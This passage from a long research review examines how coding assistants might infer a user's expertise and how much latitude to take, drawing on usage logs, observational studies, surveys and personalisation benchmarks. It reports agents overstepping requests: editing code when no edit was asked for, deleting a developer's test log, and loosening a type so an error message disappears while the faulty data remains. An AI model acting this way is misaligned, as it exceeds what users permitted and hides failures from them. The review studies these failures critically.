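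A model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. This makes the link between expertise and success partly circular. Suppose two people know equally little about a task, but one happens to ask Claude to run the tests. Her request raises her expertise rating, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success.

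A bad session can also make its user look less expert. If Claude misreads a vague request and then spends several messages explaining why the result doesn't work, the transcript shows Claude correcting the user, and a model could reasonably take that user for a novice. Conversely, users who correct Claude look more expert, but their objections are also evidence that the session failed. We can't tell from the published rates how much of the difference between novices and experts these effects create or hide.

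The gap in verified success between experts and novices may reflect their habits as much as their knowledge. Suppose both groups succeed in 60% of their sessions, but experts leave hard evidence of success in half of those sessions and novices in only a quarter. Verified success would then be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, close to the real figures. The rates of partial success suggest that novices do fare worse, but those rates also depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about managers, who had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Managers may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

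When Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records of each session, over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but nothing as simple as a count of changed lines can confirm that a user is an expert. Anthropic also learned in its pilot that its analysis tool's answers depend on how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Some questions worked well on a public set of conversations but produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is still studying similar data independently.

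To avoid the circularity, researchers would need a measure of expertise that doesn't depend on how the session went. They could rate only the first message, use earlier sessions, or give a short test, as some of the adaptive tutorials did. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used work experience as the measure in a study of tens of thousands of people who write code with Cursor. Cursor reports that he found experienced developers write more plans before coding. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* puts the difference at 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience. This fits the idea that experts settle the goal first, but the effect is small, and years of work are only a rough guide to what someone knows about a given task.

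### Automatic approval and interruptions

Logs are better for measuring tool experience, because they show how often someone has used the assistant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by their experience with the tool. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does after one prompt), compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

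Users can let Claude take more actions without approval and also interrupt it more often. A new user who approves each action can refuse an unwanted one before it happens, so rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned off approval prompts has to stop Claude while it is working. Anthropic interprets the change as a move from checking each step to watching and intervening. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and taken a while to change the setting.

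The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who find Claude unreliable may never reach that number, so the rise from 20% to 40% could partly reflect who kept using it. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from individuals changing with experience.

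None of this measures domain expertise, since the first-year student would count as experienced and the structural engineer as new. Automatic approval also doesn't measure how much freedom a user wants to give the assistant. The maintainer could turn it on because she is tired of confirming changes to indentation, and an assistant that took this as a wish for broader edits would misread her.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". That category combines overreach, such as excessive edits, with other problems, such as hanging programs, so it doesn't show how often Claude overreached. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

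Usage logs also differ on how often the assistant asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks, Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in the Claude Code sessions they studied. Claude asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code Claude wrote. Users pushed back or interrupted after about half of all prompts. These developers chose to publish their sessions and may be unusual, and the two research teams may have counted different messages as questions.

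### Replies above and below the user's level

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary chat, using 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated the user's expertise from the user's messages alone and the expertise of Copilot's replies from the replies alone. This keeps the two ratings more separate than rating both from the whole transcript would, although users' later messages still respond to what Copilot told them.

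Replies were at a proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations, but the model rated 64% of users as novices and fewer than 7% as proficient or expert. The model used the instructions that Siyan and colleagues adapted, so it probably counted some knowledgeable people who typed short questions as novices here too.

A model also estimated each user's satisfaction on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction was lower when replies were below the user's level, and on average it became negative once the user was one level above the reply. This correlation was stronger for complex tasks (−0.29) than for simple ones (−0.04). High-level replies were associated with better experiences for users at every level.

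That last result gives some support to answering everyone at a high level. The harm attributed to mismatched replies may also come from poor-quality replies. A vague or mistaken reply would get a low expertise rating and disappoint an expert, even if nobody had tried to match the answer to the user. Palta and colleagues describe their results as correlational and want experiments that vary the level of the reply.

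Users wrote more when replies were close to their own level, including novices who received novice-level replies. Palta and colleagues treat the extra writing as engagement, but it could also mean that a poor first answer forced people to explain themselves again.

To check the ratings, three of the researchers labelled 150 conversations, but they found the five levels so hard to tell apart that they used only three. Their labels agreed with a three-level version of the classifier at least 70% of the time. An assistant that needed to know a user's exact level would have trouble inferring it from a similar conversation. The study is also mostly about style, because Copilot gave users answers to read.

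### The edit the user never saw

Complaints in logs bear more directly on how much latitude an assistant should take. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to what a coding agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in about 27% of them and gone beyond the stated scope in about 10%, and about a third involved one or both of these problems. A larger share (38%) involved an explicit constraint, so a better model of the user would help most directly with misread intent and exceeded scope.

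Problems also recurred within projects. If one session contained such an episode, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% otherwise. An assistant that remembered corrections might prevent some of these repeats. But the cause could be the difficulty of the project, in which case a profile of the user wouldn't help.

An objection appears in a log only if the user notices the problem and writes about it. Suppose Claude fixes the beginner's indentation, runs tests that don't cover the totals, and commits the result, and he thanks it and leaves. The session has every sign of verified success, but his totals are still wrong. If Claude repairs the maintainer's loop and she misses the change among the reformatted lines, that session also looks successful.

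Baumann and colleagues warn that their public dataset leaves out sessions in which the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. In Claude Code's records, novices abandoned troubled sessions about three times as often as other users, so public datasets may be missing more of the novices' failures than the experts'.

Even a complete log would contain only the reading the assistant chose. If an expert accepts a narrow edit, we don't know whether she would have preferred a broader one. Comparing her with another expert who got a broad edit doesn't help much, because the two probably asked for different things. Cursor notes that acceptance depends both on how well an edit fits what the user wanted and on how readily that user accepts edits, so a high acceptance rate can come from either.

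*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from their recorded sessions. In principle, a simulated maintainer could respond to an edit that the real one never received. But a simulation can't easily predict a reaction when the recording contains no hint of it. If the beginner never mentioned his totals, his log contains little evidence of how he would respond to a repaired loop. The paper's user study usefully separates pushback from messages that add information the agent could not have had, since only pushback suggests that the agent misread something.

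A company could learn more by randomly varying how the assistant interprets ambiguous, low-stakes requests. Half of users could get the narrow edit with a note about the loop, and the other half could get the repair as well. If the company had measured users' expertise beforehand, it could check a week later which edits they had kept and whether novices and experts did better with different ones. It should present both edits as proposals, so that users like the maintainer don't have to undo changes they didn't ask for.

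## Interviews and field observation: how programmers direct coding assistants

A researcher who watches a user work may see the user miss an unwanted change, which a log can't show. The researcher can also ask why the user accepted one edit and rejected another. Several teams have studied programmers' use of AI assistants this way, but none observed more than 21 people, so their percentages are only a rough guide to how other programmers behave.

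### What developers leave out of a request

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (bug reports or feature requests) in projects they had contributed to before. The developers sent 269 prompts. They dropped four issues for outside reasons and were satisfied with the result on 16 of the other 29.

The researchers recorded whether each prompt contained "expert knowledge", meaning knowledge of the code or the project's conventions that the agent couldn't have learned from the issue or from sources like test logs. Developers included it in 49% of the prompts that asked for new code and 65% of those that asked the agent to refine code it had already written. The gap was wider among the 12 developers in managerial roles, who included it in 45% and 75% of these prompts. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the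 way good engineering managers leave the details to the engineer and then give feedback on the result.

These developers knew their projects, yet about half of their requests for new code showed no sign of it. A first request can therefore greatly understate what its author knows. Suppose half of an assistant's users know the project and half don't, and only those who know it ever include such knowledge. If a user's first request contains none, the chance that he doesn't know the project is

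1 / (1 + 0.51) ≈ 66%

In the earlier two-user example, the assistant needed to be 75% sure that it had the beginner before reading broadly, so this request wouldn't be enough. Suppose the user then asks for a refinement and again includes no expert knowledge. Someone who knows the project would do that only 35% of the time, so the chance rises to

1 / (1 + 0.51 × 0.35) ≈ 85%

The real increase would be smaller, because a person who omits such details from one message probably omits them from others too. But an assistant that decided from the first message alone how freely to interpret instructions would be using the weaker evidence. If the maintainer types "clean up this function" and then adds "the invoices depend on that total", the assistant learns much more about her from the second message than from the first, and it should interpret her instructions more narrowly from then on.

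The 49% covers later messages as well as first ones, since some developers split an issue into parts and asked for new code several times. Others may have thought of a convention only when they saw the agent break it. Even so, a larger sample shows a similar pattern. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites a separate 2026 paper by Tang and colleagues, who analysed 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They found that developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went.

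Project knowledge and tool experience seemed to affect how much expert knowledge developers put into their prompts. Those who had made more than 10 recent contributions to the project included expert knowledge in 70% of their prompts about code changes, compared with 48% for the rest. The three who had used Cursor before included such knowledge in 67% of requests for new code and 89% of refinements. The other developers were new to the agent and might have written fuller requests after a few months of using it.

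The agent also edited code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for any edits. One developer was pleased that it had "anticipated what I wanted to do", while another had to reject the edit and tell the agent to make only the requested change. In another session, the agent ran new tests without being asked and deleted the test log the developer was reading.

Developers rejected the agent's code changes only 10% of the time, but 52% of their prompts about code asked it to refine an earlier change. An assistant that learned only from rejections would miss most of the cases where its first attempt fell short. The researchers had told developers to use the AI for everything they could, so some may have kept refining an edit they would normally have thrown away.

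### How experienced developers supervise an agent

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. They watched 13 work on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed 99 others. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write software and pay little attention to the code.

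The 13 developers kept the agent to small steps. Two had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let it carry out more than six at a time. The median developer requested fewer than two steps per prompt. One wrote out three steps in detail, then told the agent to do just the first. Eight said agents might do more than they were asked, such as create extra files, rewrite whole sections of code or install unneeded packages. Small steps make unwanted changes easier to find, though they don't prevent them.

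Only 18 of the 99 survey respondents mentioned writing permanent rules for their agents, though more may have done so without mentioning it. The developers Huang and colleagues describe controlled their agents mostly by writing individual prompts and checking the results.

The developers checked results differently depending on whether they knew the subject. The nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and tested the program, and two of them refused packages the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the system fitted together.

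Years of experience would have been a poor guide to which developers read the code. Two of the careful reviewers had three years' experience, while one of the developers who relied on testing had nine.

The survey respondents were unusually interested in AI. Huang and colleagues recruited them from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and only 6% of those invited replied. Developers who had tried agents and given up on them would probably have described different habits.

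### Juniors, seniors and unfamiliar code

*From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) compared ten engineers who had worked full-time for at most a year with ten who had at least five years' experience, including one year in a senior role. Five seniors helped design a debugging task, the juniors attempted it with Cursor, and the other five seniors reviewed what the juniors had typed.

In code they knew well, both groups said they kept control by giving the AI small, specific tasks. In unfamiliar code, seniors said they used it to suggest ideas, draw diagrams or show them which parts of the program ran. Some preferred to ask questions that couldn't easily produce misleading answers. Juniors varied more. Some relied heavily on the AI, while others rejected its suggestions because they didn't want to read such large changes.

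The task contained three bugs that produced no error messages, and the juniors had 30 minutes to fix them. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed only one, and one fixed none. The junior who fixed only one had relied heavily on the agent. The one who fixed none had been wary of it and later wished they had used it more. If a user profile recorded both as "junior", an assistant couldn't tell from that label how much either wanted it to do.

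Several junior programmers noticed when the agent overreached. One stopped it when its edits "started spiraling", because the fix needed only three lines. Another, who already knew the program's framework, React, spotted an unnecessary parameter. But one junior objected when the agent correctly disabled part of the program. A novice's correction can therefore be wrong, and an assistant that learned from this one would become too cautious about a useful kind of change.

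Another junior stopped after seven minutes, apparently without noticing that one bug was still in the program. Before the task, two of the ten rated their ability to evaluate AI-generated code at 4 out of 5, and seven did afterwards. But half of the ten rated their understanding of the code they had just worked on at only 2 out of 5.

The senior programmers worried about changes that novices would accept because they seemed to work. One warned that an agent told to "fix this type error" may loosen the type, the label for the kind of data a variable can hold. This removes the error message but leaves the faulty data in place. The agent has read the instruction too literally, and a beginner who sees no error message has little reason to complain.

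The comparison between juniors and seniors is uneven because only the juniors attempted the task. The seniors described how they handled unfamiliar code, and people often describe their habits as more orderly than they are. Given the same three bugs and half an hour, some seniors might also have accepted edits they hadn't read.

### Students and unwanted suggestions

Programmers already differed in how readily they noticed overreach before coding agents became common. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) gave 21 students on an introductory course 35 minutes to write a short program with ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The program had to determine whether someone had entered more positive or more negative numbers. The researchers tracked the students' eye movements and asked them to think aloud.

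All but one student finished, though about half struggled. Those who struggled accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the rest. They also accepted more suggestions that they later reworked or removed. Students who already knew what they wanted to write could more easily ignore suggestions that didn't fit.

One student was writing a loop when Copilot suggested a line that added each number to a total. The task didn't need a total, and the suggested line used a variable that didn't exist. The student took the suggestion as a sign of what the program required and went back to create the variable.

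Another student asked ChatGPT for instructions "but not the full answer". It gave six steps, followed by a suggested solution in code. The student read the first step, scrolled down and copied the code, and later had to ask the researcher how a loop stops. ChatGPT had gone beyond the limit the student had set, but the student used the code without objecting, so the answer would probably look successful in a log.

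The students' opinions of the tools were also unreliable. One said ChatGPT had helped to "validate my initial problem solving", though the researchers had watched the student get a solution from it. Prather and colleagues conclude that struggling students often thought they had done better than they had. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been misleading about how well the tools served them.

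This was one class at a small university, and the Copilot of the time mostly completed code as students typed. A current agent can change many files after one prompt, which gives a beginner much more to check.

### How students describe and check their programs

Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, observed nine students from an introductory course and ten from an advanced one. The students had an hour to build a budgeting application with an agent on Replit, a platform that doesn't show the code by default.

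Introductory students gave the AI little information in 28.9% of their prompts on average, compared with 8.4% for advanced students. One such prompt was "The buttons appear but they don't work at all." Seven of the ten advanced students wrote at least one prompt about a specific piece of code, compared with one of the nine introductory students. One advanced student asked whether line 118 of a file was passing on the correct data.

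Both kinds of prompt can be accurate. The complaint about the buttons describes what the user sees and what should change, but leaves the assistant to find the cause and fix it. The beginner who typed "clean up this function" would have done better to write "my totals are wrong". That requires no technical vocabulary, and the assistant would know he wanted the totals fixed without having to infer his expertise.

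Students mostly judged the application by using it. About 64% of their recorded actions involved the running application, and only 7% involved reading or editing code or logs. Nine of the ten advanced students spent time reading code, compared with four of the nine introductory students. Of more than 1,000 tests, just 26 used unusual input, such as a negative number or an empty field. Most students in either group would probably have missed an unrequested edit that broke the budget only for refunds.

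The students accepted 105 changes that Replit proposed and went back to an earlier version only seven times, yet 61% of their prompts dealt with bugs and errors. They had to accept a change before they could test it, so accepting it showed only that they were willing to try it.

Geng and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which students on an introductory course ran AI-generated code only 60% of the time, and 13% submitted it without running it.

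Reading an agent's changes may help users understand the code, though the evidence is thin. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who automatically accepted the agent's changes understood the code less well than those who reviewed each file. The analysis covered only 27 people, and those who understood the code better may have reviewed more because they found it easier.

### What approval and silence reveal

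Experienced developers also approve things they haven't checked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other users. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

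A developer who would object to an unwanted edit may say nothing about an unwanted command, because the command may leave no trace in the code. Half of the respondents also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An assistant shouldn't treat either the silence or the approval as proof that it read the request correctly.

Developers reported intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Most (57%) wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, including 66% of those who had intervened over misunderstandings and 40% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, which would help both the maintainer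 and the beginner without the agent needing a profile of either.

These answers are self-reports, so they show what developers remember or are willing to admit. The researchers discarded many suspicious submissions, keeping 203 of 583, and may have removed some honest answers along with the careless and automated ones.

If experts object to unwanted changes more often than novices do, their silence is better evidence that the assistant got it right. Suppose an assistant makes an unrequested edit that half of experts and half of novices want. Experts object to 80% of the edits they don't want, but novices notice and object to only 20%. If an expert says nothing, the chance that she wanted the edit is

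0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

For a novice who says nothing, it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

The novice's silence has hardly changed the original estimate of 50%. But if the assistant counts every silence as approval, it will estimate that experts want 60% of these edits and novices want 90%. With a threshold of 75%, it will then interpret novices' instructions broadly and experts' instructions literally, although both groups want the same thing. Researchers who saw only the assistant's records could easily mistake this for evidence that novices prefer to give it more latitude.

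The assistant could get better evidence by asking novices for judgements they can make. The students using Replit tested their programs far more often than they read the code. The beginner can add up three prices even if he can't follow a change to the loop, so the assistant could calculate the total for a three-item order with and without the repair and ask him which is right.

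## Surveys: does preferred latitude belong to the person or to the person and the task?

Suppose the beginner compares the two totals, accepts the repair, and the next day asks the same assistant to tidy a cover letter. He welcomed a broad reading of his request about code, but that helps the assistant interpret the new request only if he likes broad readings in general and didn't just want one for his code.

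To test how well a person's preferred latitude on one kind of task predicts their preference on another, we can subtract the average preference on each task and correlate what remains. If preferences follow bell curves and the correlation is 0.3, someone who wants more latitude than average on one task has about a 60% chance of wanting more than average on the other, compared with 50% by guessing. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 70%.

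Surveys suit this question because researchers can ask one person about many tasks in a few minutes. However, researchers usually ask how much of a task people would delegate to an AI. Delegation is related to latitude but isn't the same, since the maintainer might hand over all her formatting and still want the assistant to read her instructions literally.

### What the surveys separate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected 1,000 responses about 100 tasks, from scheduling a business meeting to reading a child a bedtime story. People chose one of four levels, from no AI help (1) to full automation (4). Half the responses were about tasks people imagined doing themselves, and half about tasks they would ask someone else to do, such as diagnosing an illness. Most people chose one of the two middle levels, and no task averaged 3.5 or more.

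People disagreed widely about the same task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.063 for tasks people imagined doing themselves and 0.174 for the rest. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most divisive. But each person answered about only one task, so Lubars and Tan acknowledge that they could not determine whether individuals were consistent, such as whether those who would let a machine clean their house would also let it schedule their meetings.

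In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers to rate how much they wanted an AI to do each of several tasks from their own jobs, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Their database, WORKBank, covers 104 occupations and 844 tasks that people do on computers. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks.

Workers also rated each task on a "Human Agency Scale", from H1 (the AI handles it alone) to H5 (it needs continuous human involvement). H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues call these the levels workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose H4 may have been describing what the task needs rather than what she wanted.

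Shao and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in workers' desire for automation came from differences between tasks. After they allowed for age, experience, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, the share was

0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 5%

The model has no term for the individual worker, so the other 95% combines lasting differences between workers, their feelings about particular tasks, and random variation in their answers. The share due to tasks rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but a rise was almost certain because Shao and colleagues had picked tasks on which workers agreed and whose averages were far from the overall average.

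Workers rated about four tasks each, so researchers could add a term for the worker and estimate how consistent people are across the tasks in their job. But the researchers couldn't separate a worker's lasting view of one task from noise, which would require asking about the same task more than once.

WORKBank does show that experience is a weak guide to how much automation a worker wants. People with more than ten years in their occupation wanted more automation than those with one or two years, but only by 0.23 of a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. That difference is too small to tell individual workers apart reliably.

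Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had used AI a similar question. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that willingness to delegate depends heavily on the task.

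However, the area of life accounts for only about 4% of the variation in individual ratings. The nine averages have a variance of about 0.07, while the individual ratings have a variance of about 1.67. Two people asked about the same area would typically differ by more than a point, which is larger than the gap between the averages for travel and emotional support.

This survey collected nine answers from each person on very different tasks, so it could show how well one answer predicts another. Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the similarity between each person's answers when they calculated their margins of error, but they don't report how similar the answers were.

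People seem to disagree about whether to automate a task partly because some find it more pointless than others do. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) reports 620 ratings of 171 tasks from 202 workers. After controlling for task and occupation, when a task felt one standard deviation more pointless, the desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital signs less so. If her wish to delegate follows these feelings, a single value for how much she wants to delegate would describe neither task well. But some workers may find all their tasks pointless and want to delegate everything, which would be a difference between people.

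### Consistent on one task, changeable within an hour

People can be very consistent when the tasks are nearly identical. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people from an Italian technical university each saw an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, they said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. In the model of their choices, lasting differences between people had a variance of 19.08. The remaining noise in a model of this type has a fixed variance of about 3.29, so lasting differences made up

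19.08 / (19.08 + 3.29) ≈ 85%

of the variation that the model's other factors left unexplained.

That figure is imprecise because the study had only 56 participants, and some may have repeated their previous answer because a session was meant to take about 15 minutes. The study also can't separate a general willingness to delegate from a willingness to delegate questions about videos. People's choices weren't completely fixed either. They were more willing to delegate when they trusted an answer more than usual, and the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task.

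Programmers can want different help within the same hour when the work changes. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot and found that they switched between two modes. In "acceleration" mode, a programmer knows what to do next and wants to do it faster, so short suggestions suit her and long ones may break her concentration. In "exploration" mode, she is unsure how to proceed and may ask for several suggestions, compare them carefully and run the code to check it.

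Barke and colleagues designed one exercise to bring out both modes in the same person. Participants first wrote code to generate Fibonacci numbers, which the researchers expected to be easy, then plotted the results with a library they didn't know well. Only three people attempted both parts, and the parts used different programming languages, so the comparison is weak by itself. But the researchers also drew on the other sessions, and the behaviour of programmers in five livestream recordings was consistent with the two modes.

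Programmers often entered acceleration mode when they could break a problem into smaller steps. Whether they can do this may change several times during one job, so even storing a preference for each kind of task would miss these changes. The maintainer might want narrow edits to her invoicing code, then an hour later ask a vague question about an unfamiliar charting library and want the assistant to suggest several approaches.

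### The case for a personal trait

Some people may still want more control than others whatever the task. Psychologists have questionnaires for two traits that could matter: the desire for control over events in one's life (Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper, 1979) and the "need for cognition", meaning how much people enjoy thinking hard (John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, 1982). Someone with a strong desire for control might want to approve every step, and someone with a high need for cognition might prefer to work out the solution herself. If so, a few questions at sign-up would help the assistant before the user's first request.

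There is little evidence that such traits predict how much people want to delegate. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Wheeler and colleagues measured either trait. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice helped people more if they had a high need for cognition. This suggests that the trait affects how people use advice, but it doesn't show how much initiative they want the AI to take.

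General attitudes to AI are the closest substitute in the surveys, and they don't predict much. In WORKBank, people who strongly agreed that AI relieves tedious work wanted only about a quarter of a point more automation than those who strongly disagreed. Wheeler and colleagues found no reliable link between a person's general attitude to AI and how much of a task they wanted to automate. However, their model controlled for how much the person trusted the AI with that task. If a positive attitude works by raising trust, the model would hide its effect.

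Experience with AI also seems to matter task by task. People who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it, but how often they used language models in general made no reliable difference. They may have tried AI on those tasks because they already wanted to automate them.

### A stable pattern across situations

Psychologists had a similar argument about personality. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that traits poorly predicted what people did in a particular situation, with correlations rarely much above 0.3. Seymour Epstein and other defenders of traits replied that a single act is a noisy measure, and that people look far more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions. Both claims can be true, because the average latitude a user prefers over a hundred requests may hardly change from month to month and still poorly predict what she wants on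 the next one.

Later, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright found another kind of consistency in children at a summer camp. They recorded how each child behaved in situations that kept recurring, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, even though one was aggressive mainly when peers teased him and the other mainly when adults warned him. These patterns were fairly stable, and a single score for aggressiveness would have hidden them.

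The structural engineer and the student, who wanted opposite readings of their calculations and emails, differ in the same way.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could measure the four parts described earlier (task, user, user-by-task and noise) by having the same people judge several requests of each kind on more than one day, and should report the variance of each part. Suppose the user part makes up 30% of the variance that remains after removing task averages, the user-by-task part 30% and noise 40%. Preferences would then correlate at 0.3 between two different kinds of task and at 0.6 between two requests of the same kind. If the two correlations were equal, separate preferences for each kind of task would add nothing.

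Existing studies either cover a variety of tasks or observe the same people repeatedly, but not both. Wheeler and colleagues asked about nine areas of life, but only once each. Abbas and colleagues recorded 336 conversations between 12 graduate students and an AI coach over 14 days, but all of them were about planning the day or reflecting on it. A study in which 200 people judged two requests of each of ten kinds on two different days would provide both, with 8,000 judgements in total.

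Participants should choose between finished results, such as a narrow edit and a broad one, because a survey about delegation may not predict how they want an assistant to read their instructions. This would also avoid a problem with rating scales, which is that some people rate everything highly, and this can look like a lasting desire for more automation.

### Three ways to store a preference

Until someone runs such a study, designers have to choose how to store a preference without knowing how large each part is.

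| What the assistant stores | On a new kind of task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One value per user | Applies the same value | Ignores what the task usually calls for |
| One value per user and kind of task | Has no information about the user | Needs many corrections |
| A default for each kind of task, plus one per-user shift | Applies the default with the user's shift | Misses people who want more than average on one task and less on another |

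Storing a single value per user can be worse than not personalising. Suppose the average user wants more than they say in 40% of calculations and 80% of emails. With the losses given earlier and the 75% threshold, a policy that is the same for all users should read calculations literally and emails broadly, for an average loss of 0.5. An assistant that stored a single value for this average user would store 60% and read both literally, for an average loss of 0.6.

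A per-user shift avoids this problem and can carry over to new tasks. Suppose another user's rates are 20 points below average on both tasks, at 20% and 60%. With the task defaults alone, the assistant would read his emails too broadly, and his average loss would be 0.7. If it had learned his shift from calculations, it would read even his first email literally, reducing the loss to 0.4. But a shift can't help the engineer or the student, because each wants more latitude than average on one task and less on the other, so their shifts are zero.

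*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test environment with simulated users. "Operators" generally want the agent to act and "Reviewers" mostly want suggestions, so a single latitude setting for each user might work reasonably well. "Planners" want action or suggestions depending on the task. Because the users are simulated, the test can't show how common Planners are among real people.

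Whichever design they use, developers should be careful about averaging a person's choices. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), people chose how much autonomy they wanted for functions in a car. They most often chose to do the task without the system's support (level 0, 575 selections) or to have the system do it with their approval (level 2, 534 selections). Level 1 had 465 selections. Someone who chose level 0 for half the functions and level 2 for the other half would average level 1, which they never chose.

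The shifted default seems the best starting point, because it uses what most people want and needs only one estimate per user. The assistant could add an exception when a user repeatedly makes corrections that contradict the default on one kind of task. For the cover letter, it would start from what most people mean by "tidy" and lean slightly towards a broader reading because the beginner accepted the repair to his code. If he kept restoring his own sentences, it could read his requests about letters more literally and still offer to fix his loops.

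## Benchmarks: can an assistant learn preferred initiative from corrections?

If the beginner keeps restoring his own sentences, the assistant has to save those corrections and recall them when he sends his next letter, perhaps weeks and dozens of requests later. Researchers have started testing this with benchmarks that use a language model to play the user and score the assistant on whether it did what that user wanted. Because the researchers give the simulated user her preferences, they know what she wanted, which usage logs rarely show.

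### Four ways to keep a correction

Correcting an assistant doesn't normally change the language model behind it. If the maintainer undoes a change to her loop and writes "just the formatting, please", that correction affects later conversations only if a separate memory system saves it and adds it to the model's input.

The simplest memory system saves her message word for word. When she sends a new request, the system converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for saved messages with similar numbers, and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. This is a basic form of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

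Other systems, such as Mem0, use a language model to extract short memories from the conversation, like "wants clean-ups limited to formatting". They then search these memories instead of the original messages.

An assistant can also keep a running file. A language model regularly condenses the oldest part of the conversation into the file, and the assistant reads the whole file before each reply. The assistant doesn't need to search for anything, but the file has to stay short, so the model must choose what to keep and how broadly to word it.

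The last method turns feedback into rules. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, describe Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. It learns its rules in four steps:

1. Coco labels its past decisions as right or wrong. If the user engaged with a suggestion, the decision was right, and if she dismissed it, the decision was wrong. If Coco stayed silent and she later got stuck or turned to an AI for help, it may count the silence as a mistake.
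2. A language model applies the current rules to these situations and predicts whether she wanted help in each.
3. The model studies the wrong predictions alongside correct ones from about the same time, and proposes up to two lessons from each example.
4. It adds, rewrites or deletes individual rules of the form "when X, do Y" or "when X, don't do Y", and leaves the others alone.

An assistant using this method for edits might turn the maintainer's correction into the rule "when she asks for a clean-up, don't change the logic". If she later welcomed a repair in another project, the assistant could narrow the rule to her invoicing code.

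### How MemPABench works

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can learn how someone wants to be helped. It has four simulated users, each with 14 preferences whose settings can differ between work and personal life, for a total of 112 settings to learn.

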